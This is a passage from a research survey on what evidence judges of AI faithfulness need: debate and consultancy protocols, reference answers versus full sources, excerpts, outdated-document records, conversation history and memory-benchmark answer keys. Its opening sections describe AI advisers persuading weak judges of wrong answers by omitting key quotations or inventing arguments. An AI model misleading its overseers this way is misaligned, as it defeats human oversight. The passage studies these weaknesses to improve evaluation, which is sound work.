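The LLM judge without the story was guessing between two answers. Having the whole story would have raised its accuracy by 44.5 percentage points. Debate recovered about 62% of that gain, and consultancy about 13%. Human judges in a debate came close to the 89% accuracy of people who had the story. But that figure comes from the dataset's original annotators, and Khan and colleagues think it is too low for their questions, because they kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly.

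All of these experiments count correct answers and don't measure faithfulness. The story determines which answer is right, so choosing correctly is close to choosing the answer that the source supports. But nobody asked the judges whether the models' arguments were faithful to the story. A judge who picked the right answer because of an invented argument would still have been scored as correct.

#### What goes wrong

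When human judges in a consultancy made mistakes, it was most often because they had failed to get the key quotations from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites an earlier study with the same finding for human advisers, who misled judges by obscuring the relevant evidence. Checking a quotation cannot detect these omissions. In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing quotation, and most mistakes happened because the honest debater chose its quotations badly.

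Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters. A judge has to suspect that a missing sentence exists before asking for it.

Khan and colleagues also gave an LLM judge only the quotations, only the arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone, since a model defending the wrong answer could easily invent a story to fit. This fits Si and colleagues' result that people did worse with the paragraphs and a wrong explanation than with the paragraphs alone. Khan and colleagues' result doesn't show that a judge can rely on selected quotations alone when only one side selects them, because both sides selected quotations in the debates.

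Judges became more accurate as the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate as the researchers did the same for the advisers, who had no opponent.

#### When the adviser chooses its own answer

Assigning an adviser the wrong answer half the time is artificial. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added a version in which the adviser argues for its own answer. It also extended the hidden-text experiments to two more question sets, one about Wikipedia articles and one about experts' explanations of difficult science problems.

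All four LLM judges did best when they read the text directly. When they couldn't read it, seeing a debate helped three of them but not Gemma 7B, the weakest.

On these tasks, an adviser free to choose which answer to argue for was right 88% of the time. A judge who always agreed with it would also be right 88% of the time but would catch none of its errors. The LLM judges came close to this. They did well when the adviser was right and badly when it was wrong, because they found it about equally convincing either way. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. On the hidden-text tasks, judges had higher overall accuracy with the lone adviser than with an opponent present, so a good average can hide a failure to notice errors.

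This version is the closest to ordinary use, where one assistant gives its own answer and picks its own evidence. To decide whether to rely on a particular answer, a user must spot the 12% of answers that are wrong, and Kenton and colleagues found judges weakest at this.

#### Newer studies

Several later studies don't hide a text from the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats a criticism by Kenton and colleagues that hidden texts and verified quotations limit what an experiment can show about debate in general. The criticism is fair when the experiments are treated as tests of supervising smarter models. But the hidden text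 makes them relevant to judging answers based on documents the judge hasn't read, so the best evidence on that question still comes from experiments with 2024 models.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two advisers try to agree instead of competing. It proves that a weak judge does better this way than with a debate, provided that both advisers are reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. Once the advisers usually agree, the result hardly depends on the judge's ability. This helps when the advisers are right, but the judge has no way to notice a passage that both of them left out.

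## Source, reference answer or excerpt

A team that runs its own evaluation can choose the evidence itself instead of relying on what the system under review selects. It can give the evaluator the whole source, an excerpt or a substitute. The most convenient substitute is a reference answer, because many test sets already include one.

### A reference summary beside the article

Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos (2019), in *HIGHRES*, print a BBC article about ice and snow in Scotland with several summaries of it. The reference is the journalist's own summary, which mentions a weather warning for most of Scotland and the risk to drivers. According to one machine-written summary, the Met Office has issued a warning for snow in parts of northern Scotland. The article supports the mentions of the Met Office and northern Scotland, since it quotes a Met Office forecaster on snow there. The reference includes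 neither detail, so an evaluator who has only the reference could easily think they were invented.

Kumar and colleagues measured how much this matters. FRANK includes a human-written reference for every news article, so they could give the same judge the article, the reference, both or neither.

| What the judge had besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Sound sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
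|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference | about 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

The judge did no better with the reference alone than with nothing, and the small drop may be due to chance. More surprisingly, adding a correct summary to the article (last row) erased 82% of the gain in precision that the article alone had produced. The judge did catch more faulty sentences, but mainly because it went back to flagging most sentences, faulty or not. Two repeat runs gave almost the same balanced accuracies, though these results all come from one judge and one dataset.

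The number of acceptable outputs probably explains this. Anything that follows from a faithful reference also follows from the article, but a short summary leaves out most of the article, so a claim can follow from the article without following from the reference. An evaluator who treats "not in the reference" as "not in the article" will reject faithful sentences about anything the reference omits.

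This doesn't explain why the judge made the same mistake when it had the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it made the easier comparison. Checking one short summary against another takes less searching than checking it against an article, where the judge must first find the right passage, which may not exist. They did not test this interpretation.

### Questions with one right answer

If only one answer is acceptable, a mismatch with the reference is strong evidence of an error. Kumar and colleagues found that, on HaluEval's questions, the judge did better with the reference answer than with the supporting text, with balanced accuracies of 0.919 and 0.852. Giving it both raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05 over the text alone.

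Part of that lead is an artefact of the test, because its correct answers repeat the reference. A judge given the reference could accept them by matching words, and it wrongly rejected only 4.4% of them. The share of wrong answers caught is a fairer comparison, and the reference's lead there was only 88.2% to 85.0%.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports a similar split across more judges. It tested 14 decision models, which answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. On JudgeBench, a set of paired responses that differ in correctness, eleven of the models chose the right response 69–85% of the time on their own, and 90–93% of the time when they could check each response against a short answer written by GPT-5.6.

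On RewardBench 2, which also contains requests with no single checkable answer, 11 of the 14 models did worse with a reference than with a checklist of questions about each response. With a reference, the models checked whether a response's final answer agreed with GPT-5.6's, which makes sense for a sum but not for a request for advice. Part of the gains on JudgeBench also came from giving weaker judges the answers of a stronger model, GPT-5.6.

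Even factual questions often have more right answers than a test set lists. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) looks at 26 answers that counted as wrong under the test set's references but were correct according to annotators. LLM judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. The 26 are hand-picked failures, so the usual difference will be smaller. Across 624 answers, judging by the references led to 5 wrong acceptances and 66 wrong rejections, mostly where the references were incomplete. A match with a reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is correct, but a mismatch may only mean that the list was too short. These judges were assessing truth, but the same asymmetry applies to faithfulness.

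#### A case where references help with open-ended tasks

References can help even when many outputs are acceptable. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had eleven fairly small language models choose the better of two responses to open-ended instructions. The judges agreed with human annotators 73.7% of the time without a reference and 79.1% with one written by GPT-4o. Detailed guidance on how to use the reference was important. Adding the reference to an older prompt without such guidance raised agreement only from 72.3% to 74.0%.

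The task probably explains much of the difference from FRANK. A judge that must pick one of two responses can treat the reference as an example of a good response, and if the reference omits something that both responses mention, the omission doesn't favor either one. FRANK's judge had to accept or reject each sentence separately. Agreement with human preferences is also a different goal from faithfulness. Shi and colleagues told their judges to discourage content that went beyond the reference. That instruction may help judges pick the response people prefer, but in the Scottish case it would count against mentioning the Met Office.

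Judges don't always follow a reference. The judges that Lee and colleagues tested often ignored it when it contradicted their own beliefs, and in one example from *Task Matters*, GPT-4o did not mark an answer as correct even though it matched the reference answer. A judge is unlikely to have firm beliefs about what a particular news article contains, which may be why the judge tested on FRANK followed the references so closely.

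### Human raters with highlights, the plain article or a reference

In a comparable experiment with people, Hardy and colleagues had ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers highlight up to 30 words they considered important in each of 50 BBC articles. Other workers then rated summaries on two 100-point scales, coverage (whether all the important information was present) and relevance (whether only important information was present). Some raters saw the article with the highlights as a heat map, some saw the plain article, and others saw the journalist's summary instead of the article. Three people rated each summary in each condition.

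The summaries came from two systems, TConvS2S and PTGen, both now obsolete. The table shows how far TConvS2S was ahead.

| What raters compared the summary with | Lead in relevance | Lead in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted article | 6.48 | 5.54 |
| Plain article | 3.98 | 1.83 |
| Reference | 2.51 | −1.79 |

When evaluators were given the reference, the lead in relevance was smallest and PTGen was ahead on coverage. Hardy and colleagues conclude that highlights reveal real differences between systems.

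They also compared how much raters varied, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean (lower is better).

| Author of the summary | Relevance, with and without highlights | Coverage, with and without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| TConvS2S | 0.67 and 0.75 | 0.80 and 0.83 |
| PTGen | 0.73 and 0.73 | 0.86 and 0.90 |
| Journalist | 0.49 and 0.48 | 0.63 and 0.67 |

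Highlights lowered the variation for machine-written summaries in three of four comparisons and left the fourth unchanged. For the journalists' summaries, variation rose slightly in relevance and fell slightly in coverage.

Even the favorable figures are less convincing than they look. Raters with highlights gave consistently higher scores, and a higher mean lowers this measure even if raters disagree as much as before. Multiplying each figure by its mean gives a rough standard deviation, which is larger with highlights in five of the six comparisons.

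It also comes to about 38 points for the machine summaries, which is very large on a 100-point scale. With 150 ratings per system, the difference between two averages would then have a standard error of around 4 points, so the leads of 6.5, 4.0 and 2.5 could all reflect the same underlying difference. This treats the ratings as independent, and comparing the systems article by article might give a clearer answer. The order of the three conditions fits what Kumar and colleagues found with an LLM judge, but the experiment is too small to be strong evidence by itself.

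The raters were also judging importance, not faithfulness. PTGen's summary of the Scottish article contained a warning of "severe thunderstorms", although the article was about ice and snow. Neither scale directly measured this kind of error.

Deciding what to highlight is also hard. The ten highlighters agreed only slightly on which words mattered (Fleiss' kappa of 0.19), and together their highlights covered 38% of the average article. The raters could still see the rest of the article, whereas an evaluator who receives only an excerpt cannot.

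### The wrong document and extra documents

A mix-up in a system's logs could pair an answer with another answer's source. Kumar and colleagues deliberately created this mismatch in RAGTruth by swapping in a source of the same length from the same kind of task.

| What the judge had | Marked errors found | False positives per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 61% | 12.4 |
| Another answer's source | 76% | 20.9 |
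| The right source | 92% | 7.5 |

The judge found more of the errors with the wrong source than with no source, even though the wrong source had no information about them. Little in the answer matched that document, so the judge flagged far more text, and some of what it flagged happened to be wrong. The exact increase in the false-positive rate is uncertain because the rates come from samples of 50 to 100 error-free answers.

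Irrelevant documents did much less harm when the source was also included. Recall was 92.3% with the source alone, 90.3% with two irrelevant documents added, 88.7% with five and 87.3% with ten. At this scale, a team that isn't sure which passages matter loses little recall by including them all. The test doesn't cover evaluators given hundreds of pages.

### How much of the source a judge needs

Kumar and colleagues also tried giving the judge only part of the source, the three sentences closest in meaning to each claim in an answer. Together these sentences made up 11% of the source. They tested this on 166 RAGTruth answers, with a judge that also had the user's question and explicit requirements for what counted as an error.

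The judge found 90.8% of the errors with the excerpt, which was a ninth as long as the source, and 92.7% with the full source. False positives rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer with the excerpt. The researchers had predicted no increase, so the test failed by their own standard. The increase amounts to about 12 more false positives in total, because only 33 answers were free of errors.

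The recall figure alone doesn't show how much the excerpt helped. When the researchers removed those closest sentences and gave the judge the other 89% of the source, it still found 87.0% of the errors, almost as many as with the excerpt, but its false positives nearly tripled. Without the sentences closest to a claim, the judge called the claim unsupported, which happened to be right whenever the claim was wrong. The excerpt helped mainly by keeping the judge from rejecting sound claims.

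#### Exceptions stated elsewhere

An excerpt made up of the sentences that most closely match a claim can leave out an exception elsewhere in the source. Suppose a shop's assistant tells a customer that they can return a pair of headphones within 30 days. The closest matches in the returns policy might be sentences about the 30-day limit and how to send back electrical goods. A clause several pages later excludes anything worn in the ear once the customer has opened the box. An evaluator who sees only the excerpt would find the answer well supported.

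Omissions cause a similar problem. The search starts from what the answer contains, so it can easily miss a fact that the answer left out. An excerpt also can't confirm a claim that something is absent, like the reply about the second floor.

Kumar and colleagues did not test exceptions separately. Recall on exceptions could be much lower than the 90.8% average if they are rare among RAGTruth's errors. Excerpts also did not help on HaluEval's long documents, where they seemed most needed. Replacing the full text with the sentences closest to the summary changed the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.692 to 0.680, a difference that could easily be chance. Finding the relevant evidence, which the excerpt was supposed to make easier, may not have been the main difficulty.

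A cautious design would let an evaluator reject a claim if an excerpt plainly contradicts it, but require the full source before accepting a claim that could have exceptions.

### Numbered sentences and required citations

Kumar and colleagues used the same 166 answers to compare formats. When they numbered the source's sentences and required the judge to cite one for every complaint, false positives fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. This was a reduction of about a seventh, while they had hoped for at least a quarter. Recall dropped only from 92.7% to 92.2%. The citations also let anyone reviewing a complaint go straight to the relevant sentence.

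More elaborate formats can make judgments worse. When the judge received the entailment model's graph of claims and evidence as text, recall rose to 97.9%, but false positives rose to 18.4 per error-free answer. The graph had worked well in the program built for it, but the language model seems to have treated many of its links as signs of error.

Stating clearly what counts as an error helped the judge more than any change to the layout. Kumar and colleagues tested combinations of the question, the source and the explicit requirements, then averaged each one's effect over every possible order of adding them. The source raised the judge's recall by 0.32. The requirements removed 3.6 false positives per error-free answer, the largest reduction of the three, and the user's question improved neither measure. The researchers chose this breakdown after their planned one failed, so it deserves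 less weight than a confirmed prediction.

More categories of error aren't necessarily better. On a test of instruction following, a list of 25 types of requirement raised recall by 7.7 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 19.

### Documents that are no longer in force

An evaluator who has the exact document an answer cites can still pass a bad answer, because the document may be out of date. In 2008, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821, a technical standard for sending email. An answer may quote RFC 2821 perfectly but wrongly cite it as the current standard. To catch the mistake, the evaluator needs to know about the newer document.

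In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested four judges on 48 replacements of this kind. Each question asked which document specified something on a given date, and each answer cited one document. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, without any sentence announcing the replacement. In most conditions it also saw a line from an amendment record, a list of which documents have replaced which. A judge got credit only if it objected that the cited document had been replaced.

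With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the record would have caught them all, so this isn't much of an achievement. The test was more useful when the researchers deleted half the replacements from the record, so that 24 replaced documents appeared as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Both texts, no record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | "In force", as an unverified note | "In force", with a warning of gaps |
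|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than without it, although both documents were still in the prompt. Gemini recognised from the texts that RFC 5321 had replaced RFC 2821, but accepted the outdated citation when the record listed RFC 2821 as in force. Performance fell nearly as much when the line read "no replacement recorded", which was true. A second random set of deletions gave the same pattern.

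As in the FRANK experiment, the judge had the necessary evidence and a short, convenient text beside it, and its verdicts followed the short text. Trusting the record was reasonable in this experiment, though, since nothing in the prompt suggested that it had gaps.

When told about the gaps, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the errors it had been missing, but the judges' false alarms also returned. For comparison, the researchers had included 48 answers citing a document that a newer one had updated but not replaced, so the citation was still correct. GPT-5.5 wrongly called 8 of these outdated when it had only the texts, none when it was given the record, and 8 when it was also warned about the gaps. The warning seems to have made the judges ignore the record instead of weighing it against the texts. Kumar and colleagues did not try a similar label, such as "one acceptable summary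 among many", on FRANK's references.

For most of the missed citations, the judges did not mention the contradiction. When Shah and colleagues added an option to report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it in 14 of the 24 cases, Gemma in 3, GPT-5.5 in 2 and Claude in none. Gemini had apparently detected many of the conflicts before the option was added but had no way to report them.

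With only 24 cases, the ranking of the judges is unreliable. In an earlier pilot with different deletions, Claude lost only one of its 11 catches. The judges also seem to have inferred replacement partly from how similar two documents looked. Given both texts but no record, Gemma caught 29 of 33 outdated citations when the old and new titles were nearly identical, but only 2 of 15 when they differed. Judges could do worse on amended contracts, which may look nothing like the originals. The study covers only whole documents, and a single lapsed clause in a document still in force would probably be harder to catch.

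### A judge that shares the model's records

An evaluator who relies on the same wrong source as the model will accept errors that come from it. This matters if the evaluation is used to measure truth.

In *GeoArbiter*, Li (2026) had three models describe satellite images. Some facts, such as whether a building is a school, are hard to see from above, so Li added records about the location from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map database. Li filtered the records to keep facts about names and functions and remove those about visible structures. A language model then split each description into claims and checked them against the image's known category and the map records.

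By this measure, the filtered records cut the share of contradicted claims by 19% to 45%, depending on the model. But a claim copied from a record would match the judge's copy of that record whether or not the claim was true. Li therefore ran the judge again with only the image's category, and the reduction shrank to between 10% and 26%. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL, the share of contradicted claims fell from 4.9% to 2.7% when the judge had the record, and from 11.7% to 8.6% when it had only the category. Li reports the smaller reductions in the abstract.

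The second set of figures doesn't give the true rates either. The rates roughly doubled when the judge no longer had the records, perhaps because it rejected sound claims that it couldn't check, as judges without the source material often do. Neither judge saw the image. In a check of 183 claims, human labels confirmed only 60% of the "contradicted" verdicts from the judge that had the records.

Li also planted false records to test whether they would affect the models' answers. When asked whether an image showed a feature that wasn't there, LLaVA-OneVision correctly answered no 88% of the time without records and 37% of the time with a false one. In one case, a planted record of a helipad changed Qwen2.5-VL's answer from no to yes. The model's context contained both the record and the image that contradicted it. A judge with only the record would have marked the helipad as supported.

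## Conversation history

*Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) uses an invented exchange to show how little a last message can mean by itself. A user asks an assistant for a travel laptop, then adds a budget and a requirement that it run Linux. The user turns down one suggested model and finally writes "Which is better?" An evaluator who sees only that message and the assistant's reply doesn't know which laptops the user is comparing.

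Nearly all protocols for judging faithfulness need the earlier turns of a conversation to establish what the reply means, which is why AIS raters see them. The earlier turns can also be part of the source, though protocols differ on whether to treat them that way. If a user has stated a budget, for example, recommending a laptop that exceeds it is wrong even if everything the reply says about the laptop matches the manufacturer's page.

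### Whether the user's own words count as evidence

In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) judge faithfulness only against the source text. They took conversations in which one person answers another's questions from short Wikipedia passages, and had workers rewrite the unsupported replies. They define a reply as faithful if some part of the passages entails it. They use the conversation only for a separate label, "uncooperative", which marks replies that are faithful but don't fit what the user asked.

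One of their own rewritten replies shows how hard this rule is to keep. A user who is terrified of sharks asks whether the assistant surfs, and the passage is a definition of surfing. The assistant replies that it is a bot and can't surf, sympathises about the sharks, and then describes surfing. Taken literally, the reply breaks the rule, because the passage mentions neither bots nor sharks. The workers presumably applied the rule only to statements about the topic.

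*Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) defines a reply r as faithful if the document d and the conversation history h together entail it, written d, h ⊨ r. Suppose a railway's policy offers half-price tickets to passengers over 65, and an assistant tells a user who earlier gave their age as 67 that they qualify. Neither the policy nor the user's message entails this reply alone, so it is faithful only if both count as evidence.

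This wider definition is flawed because h includes the assistant's own turns. If the assistant invents a refund rule in its second reply and repeats it in its fourth, the second reply entails the fourth, so the definition counts the repeated rule as faithful. A better rule would let evaluators use the assistant's turns to understand the conversation but accept only the user's turns in it as evidence, and only on matters such as the user's age or budget. If the user misremembers the railway's policy, the document should take precedence.

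A cruder solution is to leave out the assistant's earlier turns altogether. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) includes a version of its GPT-5 judge that sees only the user's earlier messages, in case the assistant's replies distract it. This judge can't mistake something the assistant made up earlier for evidence, but in the laptop example it wouldn't know which laptops the assistant had proposed.

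#### A metric with and without the history

Nandwani and colleagues' metric measures how much the document raises the probability of the reply:

log P(r | d, h) − log P(r | h)

A small language model supplies both probabilities. To see what the history adds, the researchers also computed log P(r | d) − log P(r), which leaves it out. They compared the two versions on BEGIN, a set of about 11,000 replies that people had labelled for whether the document supported them. The metric correctly classified 81.8% of the fully supported replies as faithful with the history, and 70.4% without it. The share of its "faithful" classifications that were correct hardly changed (60.7% with the history and 59.2% without), so the main benefit of the history was that fewer supported replies were wrongly rejected.

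An older metric, Q², shows how such a rejection happens. Q² generates questions about a reply and checks whether the reply and the document give the same answers. In a conversation about the film "Home Alone", one reply referred to the film as "it" and called it a comedy. Without the conversation, Q² generated the question "What is it called?" and got "comedy" from the reply and "Home Alone" from the document. Because these differed, Q² marked a faithful reply as unfaithful.

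These gains are evidence only for the first role of earlier turns. The researchers' metric uses the history to interpret the reply but gives no credit for support that comes from the history alone. If a reply merely repeats what the user has said, the history already makes it probable, so the document adds little and the score is close to zero, even though the reply is faithful by the researchers' own definition.

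### Raters with no, some or all of the conversation

In *Context Does Matter* (2024), Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke tested how the amount of conversation history affects human raters. They used 40 conversations, typically 10 or 11 short messages long, from ReDial, a collection in which one person looks for a film and another recommends one. Raters judged the same replies in every condition. Some saw only the user's latest message and the reply, while others also saw either the three messages before them or the full history of seven.

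Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated each reply for relevance (whether the recommended film fitted the request) and three rated it for usefulness, on a three-point scale. Those rating usefulness also saw the user's next message, which often showed whether the user liked the suggestion.

In a second round, raters saw one of three short substitutes instead of the earlier messages. One was the user's first stated request, which a program found by looking for phrases such as "recommend me". GPT-4 wrote the other two, a summary of the conversation and a sentence stating what the user wanted. The table gives the agreement between raters (kappa).

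| What raters saw besides the latest exchange | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first stated request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of what the user wanted | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Raters who couldn't see the conversation history rated replies more favorably on both scales. Siro and colleagues call this a positivity bias and suggest that raters approve when they have no evidence against a reply. If a user asks for "another one like that", a rater who can't see what "that" refers to seems to assume that the recommendation fits.

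The history also changed the labels. Only 61% of the replies got the same relevance label with no history as with the full history, although there were just two labels to choose from. For usefulness, which had three labels, the figure was 15%. Random choices would match about a third of the time, so random disagreement is unlikely to explain so low a figure. The full history may have changed many labels from useful to not useful.

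Agreement on usefulness fell from a kappa of 0.68 to 0.56 when raters got the full history, but this doesn't mean that their ratings were less accurate. In some conversations, the recommender suggested a film that the user had already seen, and the user then said they would watch it. Raters with the full history had to weigh these conflicting facts and split over them, while raters with less history could agree because none of them knew about the conflict. Siro and colleagues had no ratings from the original users, so they couldn't check which labels were right.

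The study also had only 40 conversations and three raters, so each kappa has a standard error of very roughly 0.1, and even the rise from 0.53 to 0.70 could be partly due to chance. It measured relevance and usefulness rather than faithfulness, and a reply can be faithful to a film database but useless to someone who has seen the film.

The first request probably worked well because ReDial's users tend to state one preference early and keep to it. In the laptop conversation, the first request would leave out the budget, the need for Linux and the rejected model. Siro and colleagues recommend model-written context for conversations in which the user's wishes change, but they didn't test it on any. In their study, the context GPT-4 wrote did little to improve agreement. Agreement was slightly lower among raters who saw its statement of what the user wanted than among those who saw no earlier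 context, and raters complained that its summaries left out the user's emotion.

### Long memories and short answer keys

Some assistants store months of conversation and search it when the user asks about something from the past. Researchers often test them on LoCoMo, whose conversations average about 600 turns over up to 32 sessions, according to *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. Another common test, LongMemEval-S, has 500 questions, each about a history of roughly 40 to 60 sessions.

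The judge in these tests usually sees none of that history, only the question, a reference answer and the model's answer. A LoCoMo judging prompt in *EnSIMem* (2026) includes only these three items. It also tells the judge to be generous and to accept a longer answer that "touches the same topic as the gold answer".

A judge without the conversation can't tell when the answer key is wrong. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) lists 99 faulty keys among 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. One key names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation has only the words "this beauty" and a picture captioned as a red sports car. The Ferrari comes from a search term that an annotator used to find the photograph. The judge may mark a model wrong for answering "a red sports car", which is faithful to the conversation, and would accept a lucky guess of the Ferrari. In another case, a speaker says "last Saturday"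 on a Thursday, but the key gives the date of the Sunday.

A separate audit in *LazyMem* (2026) found faulty answer keys for 19 of 314 LoCoMo questions, nearly the same share. LongMemEval's keys may be better. Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, found one clear defect and seven doubtful cases, but checked only questions that one system had failed.

Answer keys can also be too narrow. In an example from *Mnemosyne* (2025), the key for a question about someone's personality lists a few traits, and the judge rejects others that the conversations support. Reference summaries caused the same problem on FRANK.

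#### Checking the judge

Researchers often defend such a judge by showing that people agree with it. In *EverMemOS* (2026), people and GPT-4o-mini graded answers to 25 questions from each test, and they agreed with kappas of 0.89 on LoCoMo and 0.98 on LongMemEval. But the people had the same answer keys as the judge and did not see the conversations, so they would have agreed with it about the Ferrari too.

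Penfield Labs gave GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, a harder test by writing a deliberately wrong answer to every LoCoMo question. The judge caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of answers that were on the right topic and missed every detail. An instruction to be generous about topic makes this mistake more likely.

*LazyMem* reports the opposite failure, in which the judge rejects correct answers. Three experts, who could consult the complete conversations, checked 3,768 LoCoMo verdicts by a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They overturned 294, of which 293 were rejections of correct answers. On LongMemEval they overturned only 34 of 1,300, split almost evenly between wrong rejections and wrong acceptances.

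The two audits are compatible. Penfield Labs wrote answers designed to fool a weak judge, while *LazyMem* used answers from real systems. Many of the rejections in *LazyMem* were unrelated to missing history, as when the judge rejected "3" because the answer key was "3 weddings". Others involved phrases such as "last week", which an evaluator can convert to a date only if given the date of the message. The experts could also see the judge's verdict while working, which may have led them to miss some answers the judge had wrongly accepted.

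A judge can also get the key and the few past messages that matter. The judge in *RealCompanion* (2026) sees a model's reply and short extracts from the messages needed to write it, but not the recent conversation. It agreed with a human reader on whether a reply mentioned a specific detail from the past in 90.6% of cases (kappa 0.80). A reply counts as mentioning a detail even if the detail is wrong, so this figure doesn't measure whether the judge can catch a false memory.

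### The same answers graded twice

*MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of an answer key with the full conversation. Yadav develops MemStrata, a commercial memory system that selects up to 24,000 tokens of past conversation for each question. A Qwen model answered from those tokens, and GPT-5.5 graded the same answers in two ways.

- For the first grade, it had the question, the key and the answer.
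- For the second, it first read the full conversation and checked the key against it, without seeing any answers. It then graded the answers with the conversation still available and the systems' names hidden.

Yadav also graded answers that the Qwen model wrote from material selected by two other memory systems, Letta and Zep. The Zep material came from an earlier run and may not reflect the current product.

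| Test and system | Correct by the key | Correct by the full conversation | Grades raised | Grades lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, MemStrata | 92.6% | 95.0% | 24 | 12 |
| LongMemEval, Letta | 87.6% | 88.8% | 20 | 14 |
| LoCoMo, MemStrata | 78.3% | 90.9% | 211 | 16 |
| LoCoMo, MemStrata (smaller excerpt) | 72.9% | 83.8% | 185 | 16 |
| LoCoMo, Letta | 66.2% | 77.0% | 181 | 16 |
| LoCoMo, Zep | 59.3% | 62.5% | 158 | 108 |

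The order of the systems stayed the same, but the distances didn't. MemStrata's lead over Zep on LoCoMo grew from 19 points to 28.

Even if all 99 of the faulty keys that Penfield Labs lists had lost MemStrata a mark, they would explain fewer than half of its 211 raised grades on LoCoMo. Narrow keys are a likely explanation for the rest. MemStrata's score rose from 47% to 77% on open-domain questions, which call for inference and often have several defensible answers, but only from 88% to 94% on questions about a single fact. Some of the increase is probably due to leniency, since Yadav found that the judge had accepted several incomplete lists.

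The lowered grades are more directly relevant to faithfulness. Yadav reviewed 30 of Zep's answers whose grades were lowered, all to questions that every system had answered correctly according to the answer key. The core of the answer was right in 27, but 25 added a detail that the conversation didn't support, usually an exact date where the speaker had only said "last week". A judge with only the key can confirm that an answer contains the expected fact, but can't check the rest against the conversation.

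This comparison isolates the effect of evidence less well than Kumar and colleagues' does, because Yadav changed the instructions as well as the evidence. The second set of instructions disqualified answers with unsupported claims, and Yadav wrote it after seeing problems with the first. No person checked which grades were better. Random variation is probably a minor factor. When Chanhnourack had a GPT-4o judge regrade 500 unchanged LongMemEval answers, only three labels changed, compared with 36 for MemStrata in Yadav's comparison. But Yadav didn't measure how consistent GPT-5.5 is.

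### When the judge has seen more than the model

On LongMemEval, the Qwen model worked from an excerpt of about 23,000 tokens per question, while the judge had the whole history of about 109,000. Yadav acknowledges that this judge can reward an answer even when the excerpt lacked the evidence for it. The judge assesses whether the answer fits the conversation, not whether the model had grounds for it.

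Chanhnourack works through a question on which the two differ. A user with 45 past sessions asks, "How many different doctors did I visit?" The answer is three, and the evidence is in three of the sessions. A simple search system gave the model ten other sessions, and the model replied that no doctor visits were recorded. The table compares that reply with a hypothetical lucky guess from the same ten sessions.

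| Reply | Judge with the model's ten sessions | Judge with all 45 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| No doctor visits are recorded | Supported | Wrong |
| Three doctors | Unsupported | Correct |

The user cares about the right-hand column, since a wrong count is no better when a bad search caused it. But scoring by that column rewards guessing and penalises a model for accurately reporting what it was given. Yadav's instructions explicitly count an unnecessary refusal to answer as wrong, even when the excerpt made the refusal understandable.

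Someone trying to repair the system needs to know whether a reply is right according to both the excerpt and the full history. The search failed if the excerpt supports the reply but the full history shows it is wrong, and the model failed if the reply is wrong even though the excerpt contained the evidence. *LazyMem* gives an example of the model failing, in which it had been given both a user's age (32) and Alex's (21) but replied that it could not determine the difference.

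Systems that rewrite old messages into notes can introduce further errors. *LazyMem* describes a case in which a user wrote that something had happened "last week", and the system's note replaced this with the date of the message, 6 June. If a model then answers "6 June", a judge who sees only the note will pass the answer because it is faithful to the note, but a judge who has the original conversation will reject it.

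How often the two verdicts differ depends on how well the system searches. By the key, the Qwen model got 463 questions right when it read MemStrata's excerpts and 464 when it read the complete LongMemEval histories, so the excerpts usually seem to have been sufficient. Yadav then asked the same questions about histories of about 1.5 million tokens. An excerpt held only 1.6% of such a history, and the score fell to 427. The excerpts must have lacked the evidence more often in this test, but the histories were too long for the judge to read, so Yadav could grade the answers only by the key.

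## Tool outputs and the record of an agent's actions

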